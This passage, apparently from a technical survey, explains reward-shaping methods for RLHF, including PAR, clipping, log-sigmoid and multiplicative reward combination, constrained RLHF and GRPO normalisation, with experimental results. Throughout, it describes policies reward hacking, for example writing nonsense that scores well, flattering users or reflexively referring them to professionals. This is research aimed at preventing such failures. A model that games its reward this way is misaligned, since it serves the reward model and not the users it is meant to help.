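The bounds also say little about flaws that are already common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which deals with models that flatter users by agreeing with them, gives an exact expression for how much any trait $g$ grows at the optimum:

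$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Suppose that 10% of the reference model's responses flatter the user, and that the flawed reward model scores these 0.2 higher than the rest. The share of flattering responses then rises to 45% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.02$. A reward ceiling of 1 doesn't prevent this, because the advantage is only a fifth of the reward's range.

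### The experiments on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Their reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They trained each policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts and tested it on 256 other prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's responses with the reference model's, judging each pair in both orders.

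With the unshaped score, the policy's responses became useless. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, one policy produced text about "captivating cosmic threads" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae", apparently because technical and aerospace words earned high scores. In an example from another dataset, a user wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The response described beaches and snorkelling at length but gave no prices.

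Fu and colleagues first tested whether high scores were the problem by imposing a hard ceiling. One run used $\min(r, 5.0)$, which counted any score above 5 as 5. Lowering the ceiling raised the win rate. Increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also raised the win rate, and it lowered the proxy score. The ceiling result is the clearer evidence for a bounded reward, because Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping the run early, which could also explain the higher win rate under a heavier penalty.

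Fu and colleagues then compared several S-shaped functions, with and without centring. Centred versions reached higher win rates, and $\sigma(r)$ did much worse than PAR even when PAR had just one reference response. They attribute this to the steep slope at the start of training, which an uncentred score may miss. Another possible reason is the arbitrary zero point, since an uncentred curve can be steep for one prompt and flat for another. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. A better test of the steep start is their centred function that is steepest at 3 and nearly flat at 0, where its slope is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. Policies trained on it had lower win rates early on and showed reward hacking later.

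The final comparison uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark in which a judge model, again DeepSeek-V3, compares each response with a baseline response. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In the table, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running minimum and maximum.

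| Method | Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over references | 70.8 |
| Min-max | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | 67.0 |
| WARM | score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{.85})$ | 47.6 |
| No shaping | $r$ | 0.1 |
| Clipping | $r$, limited to the range $\mu - s$ to $\mu + s$ | 0.0 |

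PAR's lead over min-max is 3.8 points, or 4.4 on the uncorrected win rate. Both are smaller than the lead of "at least 5 percentage points" over all competitors claimed in the abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* as ICML listed it in 2025. The current abstract no longer makes that claim. The 70-point gap to the unshaped score is easy to misread, because the table describes policies at the end of an epoch, and the unshaped run had broken down by then. An earlier checkpoint of that run (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training) would have done better.

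The differences between the leading methods became clearer in a second epoch. When Fu and colleagues continued training with PAR, min-max and WARM, win rates fell for min-max and WARM but stayed high for PAR.

### How PAR can work with a tiny KL coefficient

These runs used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.005. At that value the bound on growth in odds is $e^{200}$, so the limited range of the reward can't explain why PAR worked. The flattening of the curve is a better candidate. A gain in reward can offset the penalty on a KL divergence equal to the gain divided by $\beta$. With the unshaped score, a two-point gain always offsets the penalty on 400 nats. With PAR, raising the centred score from 0 to 2 offsets the penalty on 76 nats, but raising it from 4 to 6 offsets only 3.1, and from 6 to 8 only 0.4.

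Suppose a good response has a centred score of 4 and a nonsensical one has 6. At the optimum, PAR multiplies the odds in favour of the nonsense by only 22, compared with $e^{400}$ for the unshaped score. But if the best response that isn't an exploit scores 2, the factor under PAR is about 14 billion. By this calculation, PAR gives much more protection when the policy already writes responses that the reward model scores highly than when only an exploit can get a high score.

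In all these runs, Fu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for overlong responses from the score before transforming it, so under PAR the sigmoid also shrinks that penalty. If a response with a centred score of 10 loses 4 points for excess length, its reward falls by only 0.002.

### Fixed and moving ceilings

Clipping also limits the reward on both sides, yet it did no better than the unshaped score. The most likely reason is that its limits move with the policy's average score, though this is inferred from the formulas and no experiment has isolated it. If the running mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 1, and a response that scores 1 earns the full reward. Once the policy scores 1 on average, the limits have moved to 0 and 2, and the same response is only average. The policy can always earn more by raising its score further, so there is no ceiling over a whole run.

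PAR measures every response against a fixed reference model, so a centred score of 4 earns 0.982 throughout training. The hard ceiling at 5.0 was also fixed, and below it each point of score counted in full, as it does between the limits of clipping. That ceiling reduced reward hacking but clipping did not, which supports the explanation.

Min-max seems to contradict it, because min-max's maximum also rises with the policy's scores, yet the method came second in the table. The difference is probably due to scale. Min-max always fits the whole range of scores between 0 and 1, so each point adds less to the reward as the range widens. If scores have spread over 20 points (an invented figure), each point adds 0.05. Maximising $r/20$ with a KL coefficient of 0.005 is the same problem as maximising $r$ with a coefficient of 0.1. Min-max would then be equivalent to the unshaped score with a much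 larger KL penalty, and Fu and colleagues had already found that a coefficient of 0.1 helped. Their PPO program rescales the advantages in each batch, but this doesn't undo the effect, because the KL penalty is already part of the reward by then. A larger penalty with no fixed ceiling would also explain why min-max did not decline until the second epoch.

The log-sigmoid, which other researchers designed for combining several rewards, has a win rate 23 points lower, which is harder to explain. It has a fixed ceiling of 0, and its slope is almost the same as the sigmoid's (0.119 at a centred score of 2 and 0.018 at 4), so a failure to flatten near the top can't account for the gap. The remaining differences are that its reference point is the 85th percentile of the reference scores, which delays the flattening, and that it has no floor, so a very bad response can earn a large negative reward.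 The log-sigmoid meets the requirement in the 2025 abstract, that the reward be "upper bounded", but not the one in the current version, that it be bounded. Adding a floor and changing nothing else would show whether the floor matters.

### High scores that no longer mean better answers

PAR's reward is supposed to be a probability, so it can be checked. Fu and colleagues compared the preference scores of different policies with their win rates as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a preference score of about 0.8. A policy that the reward model predicted would win 95% of comparisons was no longer reliably better than one predicted to win 85%.

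Fu and colleagues take this as an argument for bounding the reward, but it also suggests that PAR flattens too late. A preference score of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4, where the slope is 0.16, still nearly two thirds of its maximum. A fifth of the reward's range lies above that point. At a KL coefficient of 0.005, going from 0.8 to 1 offsets the penalty for up to 40 more nats of KL divergence. Training therefore still substantially rewards the policy for raising scores that have stopped tracking quality. This is consistent with an earlier version of the paper, which described reward hacking as unavoidable in long enough training. According to the current version, how quickly the reward should rise and level off is an open question.

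### Other models and training algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset with human preferences, and used GPT-5-nano as the judge. They compared PAR with the unshaped score and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Under PPO, the unshaped score failed on three of the four models:

- On Gemma2-2B, the win rate declined gradually after about 10,000 steps while the proxy score kept rising.
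- On the larger Gemma2-9B, the same divergence began at about 1,500 steps. After 2,600 steps the proxy score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero.
- On Llama3.1-8B, reward hacking again gave way to a collapse, between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps. With PAR the win rate stayed above 0.6.

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base showed no such failure and improved gradually with both the unshaped score and PAR. Fu and colleagues suspect that its earlier training had already included reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that this made it less sensitive to shaping.

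A collapse in the proxy score is a different failure from reward hacking, because a policy that exploits the reward model keeps its high score. These policies lost theirs, so something in the training process had broken down, most likely the critic. The critic learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions, and large rewards produce large errors. Those errors carry over into the advantages and lead to very large updates. In the PPO runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR. The simpler actor-critic algorithm A2C, which lacks PPO's limit on the size of updates, showed the same pattern on Gemma2-2B. Between 15,000 and 17,000 steps, the unshaped proxy score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, and then the score dropped to 1.7 and the win rate to 0.40. PAR kept the win rate near 0.74.

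Fu and colleagues support the argument about the critic with a theorem. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the critic has to predict, is at most

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They used $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes the bound one million. This is too loose to explain anything, since an unshaped score that varied by 10 points either way would add a variance of at most 100. A simpler argument does better. PAR gives its reward once, at the last token, and no quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25. The theorem covers a case that never arises here, in which a reward near the limit arrives at every token.

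The January 2026 version of the paper had a second theorem, which said that the sigmoid gives the policy gradient with the least variance. It compared the sigmoid only with noisier rewards that have the same average, such as a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. Using the probability itself is less noisy than flipping the coin, but that doesn't show whether the sigmoid is better than tanh, clipping or any other curve.

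GRPO has no critic, and none of the GRPO runs collapsed, which fits the view that PAR's largest gains come from keeping the critic stable. PAR also made less difference under GRPO, which divides the advantages by the spread of the group's rewards and so widens the gaps that the sigmoid narrowed. If four responses have a centred score of 4 and a fifth has 6, GRPO gives the fifth an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5, with or without the sigmoid. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped score, while with PAR it fell less and ended near 0.62. On Gemma2-9B, both rewards led to mild hacking late in training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81, but this difference is within sampling error for 256 test prompts.

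All these win rates come from a language model judge. To check it, two of the researchers compared policy and reference responses themselves on 200 examples from a PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of examples and with each other on 78%. The judge therefore seems adequate for PAR's responses. The check didn't include responses from the unshaped runs, so it doesn't show whether people would see the decline start at the same step.

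Fu and colleagues report that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of a run's best checkpoint, and they see its main advantage in early stopping. With PAR the win rate stays high for longer and the reward levels off during that period, so developers can stop almost anywhere in it and need fewer outside evaluations to find a good checkpoint. DPO is often just as good on these datasets. PAR beat it under PPO on Gemma2-2B, but DPO finished ahead of both rewards on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B under A2C and GRPO, with a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B against PAR's 0.62 under GRPO. DPO also needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. The experiments covered only dialogue, and Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to future work.

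## Combining several reward models

Developers usually want a response to have several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they often train a separate reward model for each. Training requires a single number, and the simplest way to get one is to add the scores. A very high score on one property can then offset a bad score on another. Suppose one response has centred scores of +6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another has +1 for both. The first wins by 3 to 2, even though its harmlessness score implies only about a 5% chance of beating the reference response on that property. Weighting the scores changes how high one must be to offset another, but doesn't prevent the offsetting. If harmlessness counts for 60% of the total, the first response drops to 0.6 and loses to the second, which has 1.0, but a response with +8 and −3 would still win with 1.4.

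The damage can be large in practice. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-4B on a reward for correctness plus a reward for brevity. When trained on the plain sum, the model solved 22.0% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 58.1% under their own method. They also prove, for a simplified form of GRPO, that training on the sum eventually favours the secondary reward when the policy can obtain it more reliably than the main one.

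### Requiring every property at once

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the policy they want and work back to the reward. They call a response good on a property if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The policy should favour responses that are good on every property:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good on all} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

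With $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model, having labelers judge each response on every property, and discarding any response that fails on at least one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response would have to pass ten such rounds of judging.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by $\exp(u/\beta)$, where $u$ is the reward used in training. The two expressions match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all properties. Wang and colleagues assume that, once the prompt and response are fixed, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgements on the others. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each factor is a sigmoid of the centred score, so

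$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

A Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of odds, so adding raw scores multiplies odds, which have no upper limit. Adding log-sigmoids of the scores instead multiplies probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If a response improves from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference, its odds rise about tenfold. At $\beta = 1$, the raw score multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01.

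| Centred scores | Raw sum | Sum of sigmoids | Sum of log-sigmoids | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6, −3 | 3 | 1.04 | −3.05 | 4.7% |
| +1, +1 | 2 | 1.46 | −0.63 | 53% |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 25% |
| +6, −6 | 0 | 1.00 | −6.00 | 0.25% |

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling at zero, which a response approaches as its chance of beating the reference approaches 100%. It has no floor, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. For very low scores it is almost a straight line, and each further point lost lowers the reward by nearly a full point. Its slope at a centred score $z$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$. For the response with +6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, a small increase in harmlessness therefore raises the sum about 385 times as much as an equal increase in helpfulness. Training on this sum resembles training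 on a weighted sum whose weights shift towards whichever property scores lower.

The plain sigmoid that PAR uses flattens at both ends. In the table it also prefers +1, +1 to +6, −3, but it ranks +6, −3 above 0, 0, the scores of a response that matches the reference on both properties. When the bad score falls from −3 to −6, the sum of sigmoids drops by only 0.04, while the sum of log-sigmoids drops by 2.95. Because of the sigmoid's floor, the sum barely distinguishes a bad score from a much worse one, which matters most for a property such as safety.

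Because the log-sigmoid has no floor, one reward model that wrongly gives a good response a very low score can outweigh all the others. This may have contributed to the log-sigmoid's poor result against PAR. The independence assumption can also fail. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing and each gives a response a 50% chance of passing, its chance of passing both is close to 50%, but the formula gives 25% because it counts the shared property twice.

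### Choosing the reference score

The reward is nearly linear below the reference score, and gains shrink quickly above it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a good response that the policy can reach, with a score in the range where the reward model is still informative. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is not a suitable reference for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the reference model and used the 85th percentile of their scores.

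When Wang and colleagues combined the two properties, the reference scores acted as weights. The reward has a slope of 0.12 for a response two points above the reference. If the developer raises the reference by two points, the slope for that response becomes 0.5, making further improvement on that property about four times as valuable. They used the median as the reference for both properties in their best-of-n experiments and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. These references are lower than those for single properties, so each reward saturates at a lower score. They reason that improving both properties at once is hard enough to keep the policy from reaching saturation too early.

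### The helpful-and-harmless experiments

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogue datasets, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model of 220 million parameters on each and used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They ran PPO with a range of KL coefficients, and best-of-n with up to 191 candidates, a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats. They compared their method with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored it above the reference model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

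The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the weighted sum under both methods. Its lead at low KL probably comes from penalising imbalance, since there was little reward hacking to prevent there. At high KL, reward hacking hurt the weighted sum and the gap grew. Policies trained on the weighted sum reached very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. They also kept their helpfulness scores up by exploiting the helpfulness model more than policies trained on that model alone did.

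Wang and colleagues also counted how often policies used two known shortcuts when trained on one property at a time. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness score increasingly answered in lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score kept telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much less common with the log-sigmoid.

The results of the combined experiments are weaker evidence than they appear, because the T5-XXL judge was trained on the same comparisons as the two reward models and probably shares some of their flaws. The test also favours the method, since scoring above the median on both properties is close to what the log-sigmoid sum maximises. Judgments from a prompted PaLM 2 model independently confirmed the gains, but only for single properties.

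### Stopping each score at its proxy point

The log-sigmoid gives less extra reward for raising a score that is already high, but it never penalizes raising it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) aimed to stop each score at its proxy point, beyond which a higher score goes with lower true quality.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a setting that is now mostly of historical interest. The policy, GPT-2, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measures the overlap in wording with the line a person had written. The other was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 if not. As a proxy for true quality, they averaged six other automatic measures, three of wording and three of diversity. They chose these measures because both rewards could be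 overoptimised against them, and did not claim that the measures reflected human preferences.

To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and noted where the quality measure peaked. Because the rewards are correlated, the best value of one depends on the other, so they fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and took its highest point. The thresholds in their main runs were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

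Training then looks for the policy closest to the reference model whose average scores equal the thresholds $\theta_i$. The standard tool is the Lagrangian, which turns each constraint into a term with an adjustable weight $\xi_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \theta_i\big), \qquad \xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta\,\big(\theta_i - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]\big)$$

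Training updates the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$, while the rule on the right, with step size $\eta$, adjusts the multipliers. If METEOR averages 0.20, its multiplier grows and training pushes the score up. If the average overshoots to 0.25, the multiplier shrinks and can become negative, in which case training makes responses with high METEOR scores less probable. In a second version, the averages only have to reach the thresholds, so multipliers can't fall below zero and training never penalizes a score for overshooting.

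A cap limits the reward for a single reply, while a constraint applies to the average over replies. Each reply's intent score is 0 or 1, so a cap at 0.48 would only shrink the reward for a match, and the policy would still gain from every additional match. The constraint sets a target of matches in 48% of replies and, in the first version, discourages any more.

Because a constraint applies to averages, it doesn't stop a high score from offsetting a low one within a single response. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes for constrained RLHF in general, once the multipliers are fixed, the optimal policy has a closed form, which is the usual KL-penalised optimum for a weighted sum of scores. The constraints determine the weights automatically, but a +6 on one score can still offset a −3 on another. Uncapped scores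 with heavy tails also allow catastrophic Goodhart, because a few extreme responses can lift the average to its threshold. METEOR and intent scores avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 1.

Both versions scored higher on the quality measure than PPO with fixed weights, and the version with equality constraints did slightly better than the other. Fixed-weight PPO had ten runs for selecting its weights, as many as the search for proxy points had used. Lowering the thresholds by 10% gave faster early progress but a lower plateau, and raising them by 10% led to overoptimisation. Thresholds that accounted for the correlation did better than those estimated separately. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, the constrained policy also maintained its quality better than PPO.

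These results show that proxy points work as thresholds if one can measure them. Finding them requires a measure of true quality, and the experiments used the same measure to set the thresholds and to judge the outcome. Searching for the thresholds within a single run saved computation but still required that measure. The multipliers are also hard to tune. Moskovitz and colleagues limited them with a smooth function. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a language-model reward model, found that the multipliers reacted too slowly, and replaced the function with simple clipping.

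Safe RLHF uses the same method for a different purpose. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the policy maximises helpfulness while keeping the average score from a separately trained harm model below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the theoretical guarantees hold only for an average of the policies from successive training steps, and that the parameters of a large model can't be averaged in this way. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. Because this limit is still on expected harm, many harmless answers can offset one dangerous answer.

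### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI applied the safety requirement to each response when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both lie between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the content policy has $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation has $s = 0$, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains a refusal well and offers a safe alternative. The table compares the product with a simple average for a question that has both legitimate and dangerous uses, with invented scores.

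| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Full answer with borderline detail | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| General answer without the detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores gives the dangerous answer almost as much reward as the refusal, while multiplying them gives it zero, however helpful it is. In the middle of the range, though, doubling helpfulness still offsets halving safety in the product. The borderline answer gets five times as much reward as the bare refusal, so the result depends heavily on how strictly the safety model grades borderline cases.

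If $h$ and $s$ were win probabilities, the product would rank responses as the log-sigmoid sum does, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But the product has a floor of zero, while the sum has no lower limit. At the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, the product lowers the odds of the dangerous answer against the general one by a factor of 403, while the sum would reduce them to zero. The floor also gives every definite violation the same reward of zero, so a policy that produced only such violations would learn nothing from the reward. OpenAI's procedure makes this less likely, because before reinforcement learning begins, the model learns from examples when to answer fully, when to stay general and when to refuse with an alternative.

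Developers can also keep a low score from cancelling the others. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for ranking items, raises very low scores to a small positive minimum, then combines all the scores by a geometric mean. With a minimum of 0.05, scores of 0 and 0.9 give 0.21, and scores of 0 and 0.2 give 0.10, so the second objective still affects the result. A minimum would be unsuitable for safety scores, where a zero is meant to cancel the rest.

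Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with the older approach of training models either to comply or to refuse. They used two models resembling o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts, the new training improved safety for ambiguous requests and left it about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. That scale gives hard refusals the lowest mark, so part of the gain came from avoiding them. Human reviewers are a better check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the old one. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%.

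The models' mistakes were also less serious. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, though the two models differ in much more than safety training. Even the controlled comparison can't show how much multiplication contributed, because it changed the training examples as well as the reward. The one direct test of addition against multiplication comes from mathematics, where *Self-Harmony* (2025) matched the influence of the components in both versions. It found similar final accuracy, though multiplication led to slightly faster early progress.

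### Normalising each reward before adding

Summing rewards can also hide how much better one response is than another. With several rewards, GRPO usually adds them and then divides by the spread of the totals within the group. If one of two responses earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other passes one test or two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives ±0.71 for one test and ±1.41 for two. Normalising separately also stops a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger.

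In their tests on calling software tools, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO. A small DeepSeek model trained on correctness and length scored 29.4% on the AIME mathematics competition with separate normalisation and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so separate normalisation avoided a loss but did not improve accuracy, while the share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 6.5%. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, reported less favourable results after training four sizes of coding model on seven rewards. The two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and separate normalisation led by 48.9% to 47.3% at 7 billion parameters.

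Normalised scores are still added together, so a high score on one reward can still make up for a low score on another, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy suffered under normalised and constrained combinations as well. Liu and colleagues had more success when they also gave the length reward only for correct answers, which amounts to multiplying the length reward by correctness. On AIME, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had scored before training, although the share of overlong answers increased from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same condition but ordinary GRPO, the model reached 53.3%. Halving the weight of the length reward had barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit.

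*What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, after four ways of normalising each reward separately failed to beat a baseline with conditional rewards. One of the four crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the runs for those two are poor evidence against normalisation itself.

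## Grading each response against its group

GDPO and ordinary GRPO both divide rewards by their spread within a group, which removes the scale of the reward from training. A difference of a hundredth of a point can then count as much as the difference between success and failure, which changes what a ceiling or a floor does.

### From rewards to advantages

For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

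1. The policy writes $G$ responses, often 8 or 16.
2. A reward model, a test or another grader gives each response a reward $R_i$.
3. The training program computes the group's mean and standard deviation and converts each reward into an advantage.
4. It applies that advantage to every token of the response, with the same limit on updates as PPO.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the third step as

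$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, calculated with $G$ rather than $G-1$ in the denominator.

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive constant $a$ and adds a constant $c$. The mean becomes $a\mu + c$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(aR_i + c) - (a\mu + c)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

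and the advantages are the same as before. Subtracting a baseline already made the constant $c$ irrelevant. The division does the same for $a$. If right answers earn 1, it makes no difference to GRPO whether wrong ones earn 0 or −1, although the second choice doubles the gap. (Training programs usually add a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails when the spread is about as tiny.)

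The same cancellation applies to groups that differ only in how far apart their rewards are:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.96, 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.9625 | 0.00433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

In the first group, one response succeeded and three failed. In the second, all four scored close to the ceiling of 1, and the differences between their scores may well be grading error. GRPO trains equally hard on both groups. This is also why PAR's sigmoid lost much of its effect under GRPO.

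The KL penalty offers little protection, because GRPO adds it to the objective separately and doesn't divide it by the spread, $\sigma$. Dividing only the rewards by $\sigma$ shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$ would. In the second group, a $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore acts like 0.00043. If the spread stayed that small, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the 0.97 response against the others by about ten billion. Without the division, it would multiply them by 1.1. Dividing by the spread thus largely removes the limit that a reward ceiling places on changes in odds.

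### Groups that agree

When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the mean is $k/G$. The variance of a set of zeros and ones is $\mu(1-\mu)$, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Each correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A rare success therefore has a large positive advantage, and a rare failure has a large negative one.

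Bay and Yearick use this to work out the size of the whole update. The correct responses together carry a weight of $\frac{k}{G}\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which equals $\sigma$, and the wrong ones carry $-\sigma$. The update for the prompt is then

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. Training moves the policy towards the correct responses and away from the wrong ones, by an amount proportional to the group's disagreement. The table shows this for groups of eight, with the corresponding size when training doesn't divide by $\sigma$.

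| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Size of update, $\sigma$ | Size without division, $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all eight responses are at the ceiling or all eight are at the floor, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick call these groups silent. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, this probability is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 43% at 90%, 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%. The same figures hold for success rates of 10%, 5% and 1%. Larger groups are silent less often. At a success rate of 95%, a group of 64 is silent only 4% of the time, but it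 needs eight times as many responses.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight responses would produce no signal. As a policy improves, more of its prompts move towards the ceiling, so more of the computation spent generating responses produces no signal.

If four rewards tie at 0.96, the policy therefore learns nothing from them, but if one of them rises by just 0.01, the group produces a full-sized update.

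### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Two well-known variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. According to Bay and Yearick, GRPO Done Right (Dr. GRPO) leaves out the division and uses $R_i - \mu$ as the advantage. This is equivalent to training with a leave-one-out baseline, apart from a constant factor. The second group in the earlier example then has advantages of −0.0025 and +0.0075, a hundredth of those in the first group.

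Leaving out the division also changes how much each prompt counts. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. That function's slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Under GRPO, raising success from 1% to 2% therefore counts several times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The Dr. GRPO paper describes this as a bias towards very easy and very hard questions. On Big-Math, the division increases those questions' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. But the division can be useful. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

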